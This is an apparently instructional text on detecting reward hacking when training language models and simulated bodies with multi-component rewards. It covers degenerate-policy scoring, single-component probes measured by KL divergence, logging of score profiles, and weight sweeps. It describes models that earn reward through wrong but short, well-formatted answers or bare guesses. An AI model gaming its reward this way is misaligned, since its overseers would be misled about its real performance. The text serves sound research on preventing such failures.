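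The printed components show that, in this test, the penalties were too weak to cancel the reward for one step. They do not show that almost all the reward was available without walking, because the post gives no total for a controller that walks. The evidence is also one person's report of one test. The participant had first argued that the target velocity was zero at the starting position, but withdrew that claim as a mistake when an organiser questioned it. After seeing the component figures, the organiser thanked the participant for the "clarification and suggestion" and announced no change in that discussion. The competition page lists a reward function for the second round, dated 6 October 2019, but does not link it to the report.

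Another entrant found a degenerate policy by hand in about an hour. In *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, the entrant set 22 muscle commands to constant values and adjusted those values until the body stood for as long as possible, which earned about 60 points. For comparison, an organiser wrote on AIcrowd that about 5 points seemed right for a body that fell after 0.52 seconds. If both figures come from the same reward function, a trained controller that scores 60 may have learned nothing beyond standing for a few seconds. The post gives only the total, so we can't tell from it which component was responsible.

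Scoring degenerate policies can reveal only exploits someone thinks to try. A designer who tested a motionless body might have missed the reward for one long footstep. The test is also weak evidence of whether training will find a given exploit.

### Training briefly on each component alone

Training can uncover exploits the designer did not think of. Before joint training, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each component alone. Each of these trial runs, or *probes*, lasts 300 steps and uses batches an eighth the size of the main run's, so it samples about 7.5% as many responses. Joint training then starts from the original model.

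Reading a probe's responses shows what the component encourages when it is the only reward. Li and colleagues also measure how far each probe has moved from the original model, using the *reverse KL divergence*. The probe writes responses to 256 held-out prompts. For each token, they divide the probability the probe gave it by the probability the original model would have given it, take the logarithm, and average the results over all tokens. The average is near zero if the probe writes much as the original model would, and large if it writes text the original model would almost never produce.

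The *forward* KL divergence makes the same comparison on text written by the original model, so it is much less sensitive to a new exploit. Suppose the original model gives a bare guess once in 10,000 responses and the probe does so half the time. If we count each response only as a guess or an attempt, the reverse divergence is 3.9 and the forward divergence is 0.69. If the original model guessed only once in a million responses, the reverse divergence would rise to 6.2, but the forward divergence would stay at 0.69.

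The table gives the reverse divergence per token.

| Model | Auxiliary component | Auxiliary probe | Correctness probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | under 200 tokens | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | under 200 tokens | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 |
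| Qwen3-4B | under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 |

Li and colleagues treat the component whose probe moved least as the primary one. By this rule, correctness was primary every time, since the auxiliary probes moved 2.8 to 23 times further than the correctness probes in mathematics and 12 to 21 times further in programming. With the forward divergence, brevity would have been primary on Qwen3-4B (0.15, against 0.68 for correctness).

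The smallest ratio may be unreliable, because Qwen3-4B's two correctness probes in mathematics rewarded the same thing but moved 1.01 and 0.52. If that difference is due to chance variation between runs, the negative-answer probe moved only 1.4 times as far as a correctness probe can.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement does not prove a component trustworthy. Their rule assumes that at least one component has no shortcut that the original model rarely takes. The rule can also fail when the shortcut is already common. In their three-action model, a fully trained probe moves by −ln p, where p is the original probability of the behaviour it learns. If the same formula held for a model whose untrained responses are 95% well formatted and 5% correct, the format probe would move by 0.05 and the correctness probe by 3.0, so format would be chosen as the primary component. The same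 error could occur with a robot that already stands before training, because a probe trained only to save energy might hardly move.

Real probes do not always follow that formula. Before training, 64% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs already finished within 3 milliseconds, while at most 18% were correct. The 3-millisecond probe still moved 16 times as far as the correctness probe, perhaps because training led to a kind of fast program that the original model seldom wrote.

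A designer can also train with some components left out. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) did this for a simulated body performing a choice reaction task, with rewards for completing the task, being close to the target and using little effort. The body needed both the completion bonus and the proximity reward to succeed. The effort component was optional, but it could help to avoid irregular movement when scaled appropriately. Removing a component that proves unnecessary also removes the risk that it will take over.

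### Logging components and profiles during training

Once joint training starts, the designer can log each component separately to see which ones account for a rise in the total. This invented run has three components, each with a weight of 1.

| Step | Correctness | Format | Brevity | Total | Wrong, but formatted and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 25% |
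| 200 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.98 | 55% |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 72% |

The total reward rises throughout, although correctness ends at half its starting value. The last column, which shows the share of responses that are wrong but satisfy both other components, gives an earlier warning. At step 100 that share is already two and a half times its starting value, while correctness is still slightly above where it started.

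These shares reveal trade-offs that averages for each component can miss. If correctness and brevity both average 0.5, half of the responses could be correct and short while the rest are neither, or half could be correct and long while the rest are wrong and short. The model earns one component at the expense of the other only in the second case. Yuan and colleagues logged the profile shares in the run whose total rose while accuracy fell, and wrong answers with the right format and length quickly became dominant. Three pass/fail components give only eight profiles to track, but five give 32, and graded scores need cut-offs before they can be sorted into profiles.

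The log should also include a score on held-out tasks, since success on the training problems may not carry over to new ones. When the reward rises but the evaluation score falls, Verma recommends first checking the reward components and auditing the model's behaviour. The evaluation has to be large enough to detect such a fall. In one of Verma's comparisons, the ranking of results changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of about 27%, the standard error is 7.4 percentage points with 36 independent questions and 2.0 with 500. The smaller evaluation could easily miss a seven-point loss like the search agent's.

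Held-out accuracy can rise during a takeover if the model started out poor. When correctness and brevity had equal weight, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the hard mathematics problems nearly tripled, ending not far below the level that correctness-only training reached. The takeover was much easier to see in the response length, because the median response was only eight tokens long and the model was giving bare guesses.

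When Li and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, shorter responses raised accuracy early on only because fewer of them reached the token limit. Logging the share of cut-off responses helps to separate this effect from better reasoning. With the negative-answer reward, the same model kept its accuracy for most of the run before collapsing, so a designer who stopped checking halfway would have approved it.

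A held-out measure can still share a fault with the reward. If the same checker grades both the training and held-out answers, responses that exploit the fault will raise both scores. Reading a sample of responses, or grading them with an independent checker, can reveal the fault.

### Testing intermediate values after a weight change

Totals from before and after a change of weights are not comparable. Suppose a policy scores 0.3 on correctness and 0.9 on brevity. Its total is 0.60 under equal weights and 0.72 when brevity has a weight of 0.7, even though its behaviour is the same. The designer has to compare the reward profiles and the held-out task measure instead.

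Testing only the old and new weights can miss a sudden change between them. Training at several intermediate values shows whether the behaviour shifts gradually or jumps, as when the invented robot switches from standing to sprinting. If two neighbouring values give very different behaviour, the designer can test halfway between them and repeat until it is clear where the jump occurs. A weight close to a jump is a poor choice even if it gives good results, because a small change in the task or the model could switch the policy to the other behaviour.

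Averages can make an abrupt change look like a compromise. In one of Li and colleagues' calculations, an attempt succeeded 70% of the time when it did not earn both components, and the auxiliary weight was 0.9 times the primary one. GRPO settled on a policy that guessed 74% of the time and attempted the problem 26% of the time. Its average scores lie between those of a pure guesser and a pure solver, but it has learned no intermediate behaviour. The share of responses with each score profile would reveal the mixture.

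Chance variation can also look like a jump. When Li and colleagues varied the gate's auxiliary weight λ on Qwen3-1.7B, the share of short responses was 53% at λ = 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Raising λ should not make short responses less common, so the dip is probably noise. A ten-point difference between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real change. Repeating the runs on both sides of an apparent jump would show whether it persists.

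The test runs also need to match the planned run in length, starting point and model size. Lowering the weight on negative answers only delayed the takeover on Qwen3-1.7B, so a short test could have made an unsafe weight look safe. With the same reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserved accuracy on Qwen3-4B but not on Qwen3-1.7B, so weights that work at one size may not work at another.
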